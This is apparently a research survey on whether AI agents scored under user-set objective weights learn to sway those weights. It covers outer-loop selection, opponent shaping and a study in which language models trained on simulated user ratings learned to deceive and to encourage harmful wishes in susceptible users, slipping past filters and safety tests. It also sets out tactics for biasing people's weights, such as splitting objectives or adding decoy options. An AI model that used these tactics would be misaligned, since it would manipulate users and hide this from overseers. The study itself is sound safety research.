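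A weighted agent can see its present weights, which gives it one protection that the agents in the prisoner's dilemma lacked. If Q-learning keeps separate estimates for each weighting, it learns that a neutral report is worth 10 and a slanted one 9 when the weight is on speed, and that they are worth 6 and 5 when the weight is on care. The correlation with yesterday's report can then no longer distort its estimates. An agent that ignores its weights would lose this protection, and seeing the weights doesn't help against an outer loop that compares total scores.

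### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to an environment before the outer loop compares them. Whatever a learner invests then benefits the next learner to arrive, which makes the investor look worse by comparison.

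This brought cooperation down to nearly the level without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with copying after every step, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

A manufacturer could similarly send each robot to a different operator every night. A lone slanting robot among neutral ones would then average 6.2, while the robot that followed it would average 9.2. But this works only if the manufacturer compares individual robots. If it compared whole fleets, each running its own version of the software, a fleet that always slanted would still average 8.2, against 7.2 for a neutral fleet, because its robots would be sent to operators whom other robots in the fleet had already persuaded. The method also assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect each other, which may be false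 if operators talk to one another.

The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later adapted for their path-specific objective. The recommendations change users' interests and how often they visit. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selected learners by how accurately they predicted users' clicks, and 20 without it.

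With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Better predictions alone don't explain this, because among learners with the same accuracy, changes were larger with the outer loop when accuracy exceeded 60% and smaller when it was below that. The programmers built in the recommender's effect on its users, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can increase that effect.

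Context swapping had little effect on these changes when combined with the outer loop, and mainly hindered learning without it. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because each copy's users change in different ways, so good predictions for one copy may be wrong for another. Robots that need to learn their operators' habits would have the same difficulty.

Designers of weighted agents could also have the outer loop compare learners only on separate test episodes with randomly drawn weights. A robot's past reports could not affect those draws, so slanting its reports would only lower its score. The manufacturer could then no longer use results with real operators to select learners, and would lose any useful information in those results.

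### Agents trained across episodes on purpose

Other researchers deliberately reward agents for results across episodes. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a robot to play air hockey against a robot striker. The striker kept one strategy during each interaction, then changed it to aim away from where the learner had last blocked. The learner earned a bonus for blocking shots on the left.

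A short-sighted version of the learner maximised its reward in the current interaction, and a long-sighted version maximised its discounted reward across interactions. Against the short-sighted version, the striker aimed left, middle and right equally often. The long-sighted version led the striker to alternate between left and middle, so that 41% of the striker's shots went left. The short-sighted version averaged a reward of 1.0 per interaction and the long-sighted one 1.15, although the reward had no term for influence. In simulations where all of the other agent's strategies were equally useful to the learner, the two versions did equally well, just as the delivery robot gains nothing from a choice between two runs of equal value.

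This setup is close to one in which a person sets the weights between episodes, but the striker followed a simple rule that the experimenters had written. Xie and colleagues wanted to test the long-sighted version against people but found it too brittle. A later paper, *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), continues this work and again treats influence as a natural outcome of maximising reward across interactions.

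Some language-model agents now learn across episodes too. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give an agent up to three attempts at a task and let it carry written reflections from one attempt to the next. The agent's return is

G = g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂

where g₀, g₁ and g₂ are the returns from the three attempts and γ says how much later attempts count. In the puzzle game *Minesweeper*, this agent succeeded on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best agent trained on single attempts. Within three attempts it succeeded 74.4% of the time and the other agent 55.1%. It had learned to accept a worse start for the sake of later attempts.

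The delivery robot makes the same kind of trade when it loses 1 point today to gain 2 tomorrow. Under this formula, slanting a report raises the robot's total if γ is above 0.5, and Jiang and colleagues use 0.6 by default. Their agents had no opportunity to slant a report in this way, because every attempt restarts the task from the same state and only the agent's memory carries over. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *MAGE* (2026) use similar memories of past attempts, the former to train agents that search for information.

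In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* by Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), the agent's behavior does change how its partner plays in later episodes. Two copies of a small language model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. One learned after every episode, while the other, the shaper, learned only after five episodes, from its total reward. The shaper ended with 3.96 points per round and its partner with 0.10, because the shaper had led the partner to keep cooperating while the shaper defected. When both copies learned after every episode, each ended with 1.00.

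In a different game, where both players do best by coordinating, a shaper raised both players' scores from 1.30 to 3.96. An agent rewarded across episodes can therefore help its partner or exploit it, depending on the payoffs. In both games, the partner was an algorithm that adjusted itself after every episode to earn more reward. People who set objective weights may be easier or harder to steer than such an algorithm, and these games provide no evidence either way.

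An agent that remembers its users can influence them more easily, but it gains from doing so only if something rewards it over several sessions. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) studies agents that remember a user's preferences over 20 sessions, and *HabitusMem* (2026) models the user as a hidden preference state that develops with every interaction. Either kind of memory could help an agent learn how a particular operator responds to its reports. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes deliberately rewarding agents over many tasks, through reviews and promotions. In its simulation, agents with contracts renewed in this way had an average effort of 0.556, compared with less than 0.004 under fixed contracts. If the reviews depended on scores under weights that the user kept revising, the agent would also gain from influencing the revisions.

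When an agent learns continually, it may be unclear where one episode ends. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that calling a task episodic does not settle whether the boundary matters to the agent. Designers therefore need to check how long a period each part of the training adds up reward over, including any process that chooses between versions of the agent.

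*Open Problems with Myopia* warns that an agent may care about later episodes even if its training counts only immediate rewards. In its example, pressing a button earns an agent 1 point in the current episode but loses it 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button may be pursuing a longer-term goal that its training never rewarded.

### Agents that ignore their weights

An agent may also fail to behave as its weights specify. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show that standard measures can miss this completely. They compared a weight-conditioned agent with two agents that received no weights, in multi-objective versions of *Tetris*, *Snake* and a team battle game. They trained each kind of agent 30 times per game, chose the best runs, and tested the weight-conditioned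 agent with 30 evenly spaced weightings.

Expected utility, one standard measure, is an average of scores across weightings. The score for each weighting comes from the best return vector the agent achieved for it anywhere in testing, even if the agent produced that vector under a different weighting. The measure therefore assumes that the agent always chooses the right behaviour. A delivery robot might make careful runs when its operator asks for speed and fast runs when the operator asks for care. It would get the highest possible expected utility while scoring zero for every operator who put all the weight on one objective.

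De las Heras Molins and colleagues instead propose a rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. It is 1 if more weight always brings a higher return, about 0 if there is no consistent relation, and −1 if more weight always brings a lower return.

| Game | Expected utility with weights | Best expected utility without weights | Rank correlations of the weight-conditioned agent |
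|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | 1.690 | 2.307 | Deaths 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |
| *Snake* | 1.971 | 1.990 | Food −0.160, corpses −0.655, deaths 0.959 |
| *Tetris* | 5.817 | 5.706 | Combos 0.874, dropping 0.733, rotating 0.695 |

In two of the three games, an agent that could not respond to weights had higher expected utility than the weight-conditioned agent. The correlations also show that the weight-conditioned agent followed some weights but not others. In *Snake*, raising the weight on corpses lowered the return on them, which the researchers think may indicate a problem in the reward design.

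An agent that always does exactly what its operator wants can still have a correlation below 1. The ideal reservoir agent, for example, has only two policies and switches between them once, when the weight on power passes 0.46. With evenly spaced weights, its rank correlation for power would be about 0.86.

Ignoring the weights and influencing the person who sets them are separate failures, and an agent can do both. Under realised-weight scoring, a delivery robot that always makes the fast run expects 3 points after a neutral briefing and 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 after one slanted towards speed. It therefore gains 4 points by slanting the briefing, while a robot that follows its weights gains only 1. If the robot that always makes the fast run instead scored future outcomes by its current weights, it would gain nothing from slanting, because the operator's choice would not change what it did.

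A test for influence must therefore first show that the weights change the agent's behaviour. Otherwise, a tester who finds no influence can't tell whether training removed the gain from influence or the agent never learned what the weights do. The tester should set the weights at random and check each objective separately. If people will revise the weights during a run, the check should include such a change. For example, De las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotating pieces halfway through a game of *Tetris*, and after a short delay the agent rotated them much more often.

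The tester can then let the agent's conduct affect the weights and compare its behaviour with that of an agent trained in the same way on weights it cannot affect. Running this comparison first with rewards counted within episodes and then with rewards counted across them would show whether an outer loop had restored the gain from influence. The *Snake* agent would suit this test poorly because only its weight on deaths reliably has the effect a person would expect.

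## Experiments with language models that have adjustable weights or learn from users

A test for influence requires an agent that follows its weights and a person who reacts to what it does. Language models are good candidates for the agent because researchers have trained some to trade off objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness according to weights the user picks, and others to earn high ratings from users who read their replies. So far, researchers have studied these two kinds of training separately.

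### Merging models trained on separate objectives

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores in a weighted sum, but each set of objective weights requires a separate training run.

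Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one model per reward, all from the same starting model. They then average the models' parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂

The user chooses the shares λ after training, by setting them equal to the objective weights or by trying several mixtures on sample prompts. This works only if averaging two networks doesn't badly degrade their performance. In tests with LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the merged models offered trade-offs close to those of models trained on weighted sums of the objectives. They did slightly worse at summarising news and slightly better at summarising Reddit posts.

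Each model in this training learns from a single reward, without objective weights, so the training cannot reward a response for changing the weights a user later picks.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, do train one model per weighting, but without reinforcement learning. They start from a fixed collection of response pairs that people have already compared on one objective, such as helpfulness. Let L(y) be the logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes a response y than the starting model did. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, training raises

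(β/w₁)[L(y₊) − L(y₋)] − (w₂/w₁)[r₂(y₊) − r₂(y₋)]

where β limits how far the model moves from its starting point and r₂ is the reward on the other objective. If the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, the second part is already positive, so the model has less need to favour that response. The method uses about a third of the computation of the reinforcement learning version. The weights are constants in the formula, and people made the comparisons before training began, so the model's own output affects neither.

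### Writing the trade-off into the prompt

A single model can serve every user if it reads the desired trade-off from its prompt. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) score every response in a dataset with the reward models, write those scores into the prompt, and train the model to reproduce the response. After training, a formula converts a user's weights into target scores for the prompt. In most of the experiments, the formula gives the maximum target score to any objective with at least an equal share of the weight, and reduces the target in proportion for smaller shares. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the targets are the maximum on the first objective and 40% of the way up the range on the second.

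In a later stage, the model writes new responses to assigned targets and learns from the best ones. Its output therefore affects its own training data, but not the targets or the weights anyone gives to the objectives.

More recent methods put the weights in the prompt. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains one of its models with a block of text that lists each objective with its weight and tells the model to maximise its weighted score. Each training example keeps one randomly drawn weighting throughout. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, begin each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and use reinforcement learning to raise the weighted score of the response. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, their model listed some with all the weight on helpfulness, added a reminder about licences and local laws at equal weights, and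 refused with all the weight on harmlessness.

Training this model took 8.95 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 101.94 hours for eleven separate models. It also responded to weights on a different pair of objectives when the experimenters changed only the prompt, covering four to five times the range of the untrained model. A model like this would pass the preliminary check that changing the objective weights changes its behaviour.

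### Why one response earns nothing for changing the weights

All the methods that train on stated weights with reinforcement learning have roughly the same objective. For a prompt x, a response y and weights w drawn from a distribution p, the model maximises the average of

w·r(x, y), with w drawn from p and y written after reading x and w

The weights are fixed before the model starts writing, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. If it urged the user to care less about safety, its reward for that response would still be calculated from the reward models' scores using the original weights.

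Some methods change the distribution p during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts the reward weights as training goes on. One version bases the adjustments on how good a range of trade-offs the model has reached. Lee and colleagues train against an adversary by shifting the distribution after each round towards the weightings on which the model currently performs worst, so the model's behaviour in one round affects the weightings it receives in the next.

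Each round of the algorithm uses 8 responses to update the distribution and a separate batch of 64 to train the model, so no response is rewarded for its effect on later weights. If an outer loop selected models by their total score over many rounds, a model might gain by doing badly on easy weightings for a while, because the adversary would then send it more of them.

Other methods take part of the choice of weights away from the user. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) infers suitable weights from each prompt. In a long conversation, the prompt could include the model's earlier replies, which might then affect the inferred weights. The model would gain from this if training added up reward over the whole conversation. *MATO* (2026) treats the user's weights as initial values and optimises while the response is being written. Because the best attainable score is convex in the weights, such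 a procedure would tend towards extreme weights if it looked for those with the highest total score, and it wouldn't have to persuade anyone to change them.

As expected, single-response training with preset weights thus gives no direct reward for swaying the user in these designs, but this is a deduction from how they work rather than an experimental result. Lee and colleagues tested eleven preset weightings with reward models as judges, so there was no user to influence. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), which predicts the weights for a robot's user from that user's preferences, explicitly assumes that those preferences don't change. A reward model trained on human judgements might also favour flattering or one-sided responses, which could shift a user's next choice of weights even though no training run rewarded the shift.

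### Training on the ratings of simulated users

The best evidence that language models can learn to influence users for reward comes from a setup without objective weights. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. They then trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations, treated as having received a thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth, treated as having received a thumbs down.

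They built four environments, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total:

| Environment | Turns | What raises the user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Not hearing that the booking tool failed, which the user can't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
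| Action advice | 2 | A good experience after trying something risky | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

When all users rated in these ways, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The action-advice environment is the most relevant to objective weights. A user unsure whether to try smoking, for example, reads the model's reply and then decides. Another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, a random draw settles it, and the result affects the user's later rating. Training uses the average rating over both turns, so it credits the first reply with part of what follows. The causal path has the same form as the one from the delivery robot's briefing to its score:

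reply → user's choice → later rating

The model learned to influence the users' choice to improve what happened afterward. But the users were choosing what to do, not how to score the model. The experimenters also stipulated that the risky action turned out well, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

A rating is a more direct target than a weighting because the rating is itself the reward, and a model can raise it simply by pleasing the user. A new weighting brings no reward when the user enters it. The model benefits only if its next response scores higher under the new weights and training attributes that improvement to the earlier reply. That connection may be harder to learn. The experiments also did not test whether users' values changed. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, a term they think suits deeper and more lasting changes in a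 person.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

Because most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated harmful encouragement highly, while users described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

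The model could learn which users were susceptible without being told. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to use the colour. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. With both groups equally common, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to depend on how common susceptible users are, since a model that can't tell the groups apart has to guess which kind of user it is talking to.

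Averages can therefore hide influence over objective weights. Suppose a robot's briefings raised the probability of choosing speed from 0.3 to 0.8 among 2% of operators and did not affect the rest. The overall share choosing speed would rise by one percentage point, which a manufacturer would probably attribute to chance.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

One of the two kinds of safeguard that Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' results on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, so the models looked safer than they were. The tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

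The other safeguard was a second language model that removed harmful conversations before training. The experimenters tried versions of this filter with a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

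In booking assistance, filtering changed how the model deceived users. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead cast doubt on whether the user should book. This happened even though the filter had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive. A similar filter on the delivery robot's briefings might catch false statements about the roads but miss an accurate briefing that mentioned only the advantages of speed.

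The models' written reasoning wasn't a dependable guide either. When the experimenters had a trained model reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An auditor reading that reasoning would rarely have seen the model admit that it planned to win a higher rating.

All of these results depend on users designed by the experimenters, who did not repeat the work with real users because of the expense and ethical problems. They cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead real people who were judging their answers. That study supports the general finding but doesn't involve people setting weights.

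### Real reactions, longer conversations and memory

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved closer to deployed systems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot will give a response a "Love" reaction, and combines it in training with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety. The predicted reaction sometimes penalises justified refusals, because users seldom give refusals a "Love" reaction. Users supply a score on one objective but don't control its weight. The reward model scores one response at a time, so the chatbot gets no extra reward for changing how the user will react later.

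In longer conversations, a model can gain from an early reply's effect on the scores of later ones. In the multi-turn experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a simulated user keeps the conversation going, a reward model scores each reply in light of everything before it, and the language model's reward is the average score. The language model learned some of the same tricks as in single-response training, such as asking several questions at once or framing questions as a list of options. It was exploiting a fixed reward model, since the simulated user set neither the scores nor the weights.

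Other systems reward a model for learning what the user wants. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) has a model state the user's preference at every turn and compares the statement with a known correct answer. If the experimenters fix these answers in advance, the model gains only by discovering them, much as under direct learning. The model could also gain by making the user easier to predict if the answers changed with the user's preferences.

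*PEARL* (2026) trains a calendar assistant over many rounds, and the assistant keeps a memory of the preferences it has inferred. Two of its rewards, one for ranking options well and one for using the memory, have weights that change from round to round. These weights depend only on the round number, so the assistant can't affect them. The user provides evidence about preferences but never sets a weight.

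How training assigns credit to each turn also matters. *UserRL* (2025) compares several schemes. One gives every turn the same signal, while another, called reward-to-go, credits each turn with the discounted rewards that come after it. If a user changed the weights halfway through a conversation, reward-to-go would credit the earlier replies with any resulting increase in score.

Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

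### A direct test

None of these studies lets a model affect the weights a user sets and then scores the model by those weights. No published experiment that does this has been found, although one may exist. Existing methods would be enough to run one with two-turn conversations.

In one possible experiment, a model reads weights for brevity and thoroughness from its prompt, and a simulated user needs a report. In the first turn, the model explains the trade-off between the two objectives for this report. The user then enters the weights, and the model writes the report in the second turn. Reward models score the report under those weights. Training uses reward-to-go, so the report's score also counts as reward for the explanation. A separate check deducts a point if the explanation is slanted.

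The experiment compares two copies of the model. The first copy's weights are the ones its user enters after reading the explanation, so they can depend on the conversation. The second copy's weights are recorded from users' choices at the same stage of the first copy's training and shuffled so that they don't depend on the current conversation. Both copies therefore train on the same mix of weights. Drawing the second copy's weights at random would be simpler, but a difference between the copies might then come from a difference in the mix.

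Suppose the best short report scores 10 and the best thorough report scores 6, like the delivery robot's fast and careful runs. Suppose also that users respond as the robot's operator did, so a slant raises their probability of choosing brevity from 0.3 to 0.8.

| Condition | Neutral explanation | Slanted towards brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Dependence off, 30% of recorded choices for brevity | 7.2 | 6.2 |
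| Dependence off, 80% of recorded choices for brevity | 9.2 | 8.2 |

With the dependence on, slanting gains the model a point. With it off, slanting loses a point whatever the recorded choices were.

Before training, the experimenters should confirm that each weight changes the reports and that hand-written slanted explanations influence the simulated users. They should also train a third copy that is rewarded directly for the weight users put on brevity. If even this copy failed to learn to slant its explanations, a negative result in the main comparison would show only that the training algorithm was too weak.

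After training, the experimenters would stop all learning and have each copy explain the trade-off to the same new users, played by a different language model. They would then measure the weights these users enter. With about 360 conversations per copy, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of users who choose brevity. They would need to repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same procedure can produce different results. They should also include users who differ in how easily they are swayed and report results separately for each group, in case the model targets only a few of them.

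A difference between the copies could still mean only that training with responsive users makes a model pushier in general. Changing the scores would test this. As with the delivery robot, the slant should disappear if the best thorough report also earned 10 points, and turn towards thoroughness if it earned 18. To test current-weight scoring, the experiment could score the report by the weights the user had entered before the explanation. If the user's later choice still determined which report the model wrote, the model should learn to persuade the user to keep the original weights.

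## Experiments with people: how presentation changes the weights they give

The delivery example assumes that a slanted briefing raises the share of operators who choose speed from 0.3 to 0.8. Since the 1980s, researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis have studied how much presentation changes the weights that real people give. These researchers help people such as water managers and energy planners score each option on several objectives and add up the scores, using weights that those people supply. Their experiments use questionnaires and interviews, and nobody in them gains from particular answers. But an agent that prepares the questions could control many of the features that were found to affect the weights.

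### Splitting and grouping objectives

Suppose one form asks an operator to divide 100 points between speed and care, and another asks about delivery time, punctuality and care. If the operator's priorities stay the same, delivery time and punctuality should together get the points that speed got before. People often give them more, a tendency called the splitting bias. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which participants weighted three objectives, divided into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail got significantly higher weights under several methods of asking for them. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

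In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested whether instruction and training could prevent this. Local residents and university students weighted objectives for regulating a real lake and river system. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents gave an objective a total weight that grew in proportion to the number of parts listed. If an operator who would weight speed and care equally behaved like those residents, splitting speed in two would raise its total weight from 1/2 to 2/3. The delivery robot's best attainable score would then rise from 5 to 6.67.

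This can happen by accident in the review-and-adjust cycle described earlier. For example, a city might add a separate objective for pollution near schools. If the next form lists it beside general pollution, the total weight on pollution may rise more than anyone intended.

The effect on any one person is harder to predict. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, criticize the early studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that splitting an objective can lower its weight as well as raise it. An agent with a single operator therefore couldn't count on splitting to help, though an agent with thousands of operators could gain on average or learn which ones react the way it needs.

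Many forms ask people to weight broad headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its parts. Suppose one heading is speed and the other is care, which is divided into school zones, parked cars and fragile parcels. An operator who thinks all four items are equally important should put 0.25 on speed, which makes the careful run best. But if the operator gives the two headings equal weight, speed gets 0.5 and the robot makes the fast run.

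Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, looked for this pattern, which they call the asymmetry bias, in 230 sets of weights from 61 published environmental and energy cases. In 71% of the 103 sets that allowed the comparison, items under the heading with the fewest parts had a higher average weight than items under the heading with the most. In 20 of the 65 sets used for a narrower test, the most heavily weighted item came under a heading that did not have the highest weight, and in 17 of those 20, that heading had the fewest parts.

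These were real decisions, not classroom exercises, but nobody knows the participants' true weights. A planner may list an objective on its own because it is the most important. Marttunen and colleagues also found no support for a second suspected bias, toward equal weights. Across 96 sets of weights for the main headings, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43.

The number of objectives matters too. The highest weight on one objective averaged 0.40 in cases with up to five objectives and 0.18 in cases with more than fifteen. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since the weights have to sum to one. Even so, Marttunen and colleagues warn that many minor objectives can together override the most important one. An agent that could propose new objectives could lower the weight of one it scores badly on by adding others, without arguing against it.

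### The range of outcomes on the menu

In decision analysis, analysts usually rescale each objective so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. The objective's weight is how much the step from worst to best is worth. If a new proposal increases the gap between the cheapest and most expensive options from €100,000 to €500,000, the weight on cost has to rise, because the step from 0 to 1 now covers five times as much money.

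In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the attribute ranges and found that participants changed their weights by less than the theory requires under both methods tested. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments and found that weights did not respond to the range when participants rated importance directly.

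The consequences can be large. Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times as much weight as a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may have held that view, or may have been rating acceptance and cost in general without considering the amounts involved.

An agent that writes the menu can exploit this by adding an option that nobody will choose. Suppose the delivery robot's menu rescales each objective between the worst and best runs on offer. The fast run scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, and the careful run scores 0 and 6. An operator with a weight of 0.4 on speed rates them as follows:

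fast: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

careful: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Now the robot adds a reckless run that is no faster than the fast one and scores −6 for care. The range for care doubles, so the fast run moves up to the middle of it. If the operator keeps the same weights, the ratings become:

fast: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

careful: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The menu now recommends the fast run. An operator who adjusted fully would raise the weight on care to 0.75, and the careful run would still win. In the menu setup described earlier, the robot earns 10 points if the operator picks the fast run and 6 if the operator picks the careful one, so the reckless entry is worth 4 points to the robot. As with the decoys, a carefully pruned menu would prevent this, unless the reckless run were very slightly faster than the fast one.

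### Starting numbers and the words beside them

The starting number on a form influences the weights people give. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, a dissertation based on several experiments, Pöyhönen (1998) argues that people mostly use numbers to express a ranking, moving up or down from the starting value in nearly even steps. In one standard method, the least important objective gets 10 points and people score the others upward from there. In another, the most important objective gets 100 points and people score the others downward. Pöyhönen's example is a person who answers 10, 20, 40 and 70 under the first method, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 for the same four objectives under the second. When the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the top objective has a weight of 0.50 under the first method and 0.29 under the second.

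With two objectives, such a person might answer 10 and 20 on one form, and 100 and 90 on the other. The delivery robot's best attainable scores would be:

| Operator ranks first | Form starts at 10 | Form starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6.67, from a fast run | 5.26, from a fast run |
| Care | 4.00, from a careful run | 4.74, from a fast run |

A robot with access to its operator's ranking would therefore do best by showing the form that starts at 10 to operators who rank speed first, and the other form to operators who rank care first. In the bottom right cell, the operator ranked care first but still gets a fast run.

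The problem also arises when people answer in words. Some methods let people say that one objective is "strongly more important" than another and convert the phrase into a ratio. Pöyhönen reports an experiment that tested two conversions. Participants chose this phrase in 22% of comparisons when it stood for a ratio of 5 and in 18% when it stood for 2.33. With two objectives, the same words would give the favoured one a weight of 0.83 or 0.70, depending on a conversion table that the person may never look at.

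The most detailed recent test concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the number one starts from. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, recruited 440 people in six European countries and analysed the answers of 336. The participants compared imaginary flats by rent, distance to work and distance to the shops. For example, a participant might say how far the rent would have to fall from €1,500 to be as valuable as cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km. Someone who stays too close to €1,500 names too small a drop, which makes each euro seem more valuable and so gives rent too much weight.

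The researchers wrote two sets of these questions. The first asked people to adjust their most important attribute to match improvements in the others. The second asked them to adjust the more important attributes to match an improvement in the least important one. Every participant answered both sets, and the researchers also calculated weights from the two sets combined.

| Questions used | Most important attribute | Middle attribute | Least important attribute |
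|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Match the least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both sets | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The differences between the two sets were small on average, but they were statistically significant and in the predicted directions. For one participant, the weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.66. Sun and colleagues then used each person's weights to rank simulated sets of five flats. The rankings from the two sets of questions had an average correlation of 0.69, meaning roughly 15% of pairs of flats were in opposite orders. The results are consistent with anchoring, but the experiment did not vary the starting level itself, so it cannot separate anchoring from other kinds of inconsistency.

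A shift of 0.04 in the weight on speed would give a delivery robot 0.4 more points for making the fast run. That is too little to justify a slant that lowers its score by a point, but choosing one set of questions over the other may not lower its score, in which case any gain would justify the choice.

### Asking people to compare policies

Designers of multi-objective agents often avoid numerical weights and have people compare policies instead. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of doing this in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. Their software statistically estimates how much the user values each trade-off and uses the estimate to pick the next policy to show. In a pairwise comparison, the user chooses between the new policy and the winner of the previous round. In ranking, the user places the new policy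 in an ordered list of everything shown so far. In clustering, the user picks a single best policy and sorts the others into groups.

With simulated users and five objectives, ranking and clustering found better policies than pairwise comparison did. The researchers then recruited 50 people online to choose between job offers that differed in salary, days at home and length of probation. Each person had one minute per method and answered on behalf of a described character, so the researchers could check the answers against that character's preferences. With these participants, all the methods did about equally well. People answered about 15 pairwise questions in the minute, and 8 to 10 questions with the other methods. Ranking was the most popular method, but people more often felt that the software understood them when they made pairwise comparisons.

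Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also used the software to choose among 75 signal settings with 11 objectives. They settled on the same setting when ranking and on different ones when making pairwise comparisons. Ranking may therefore be more reliable, but two people are far too few to establish that. The online study could not show whether any method changes what people themselves want, because its participants answered for a fixed character.

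Older comparisons don't identify a clearly best method either. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* compared four ways of asking for weights. The trade-off method had the worst internal consistency. Pricing out, which expresses objectives in money, disagreed most with the other methods but came closest to weights obtained from managers at the US Department of Energy. The most consistent method may therefore not be the most accurate, and agreement with managers is only a proxy for accuracy.

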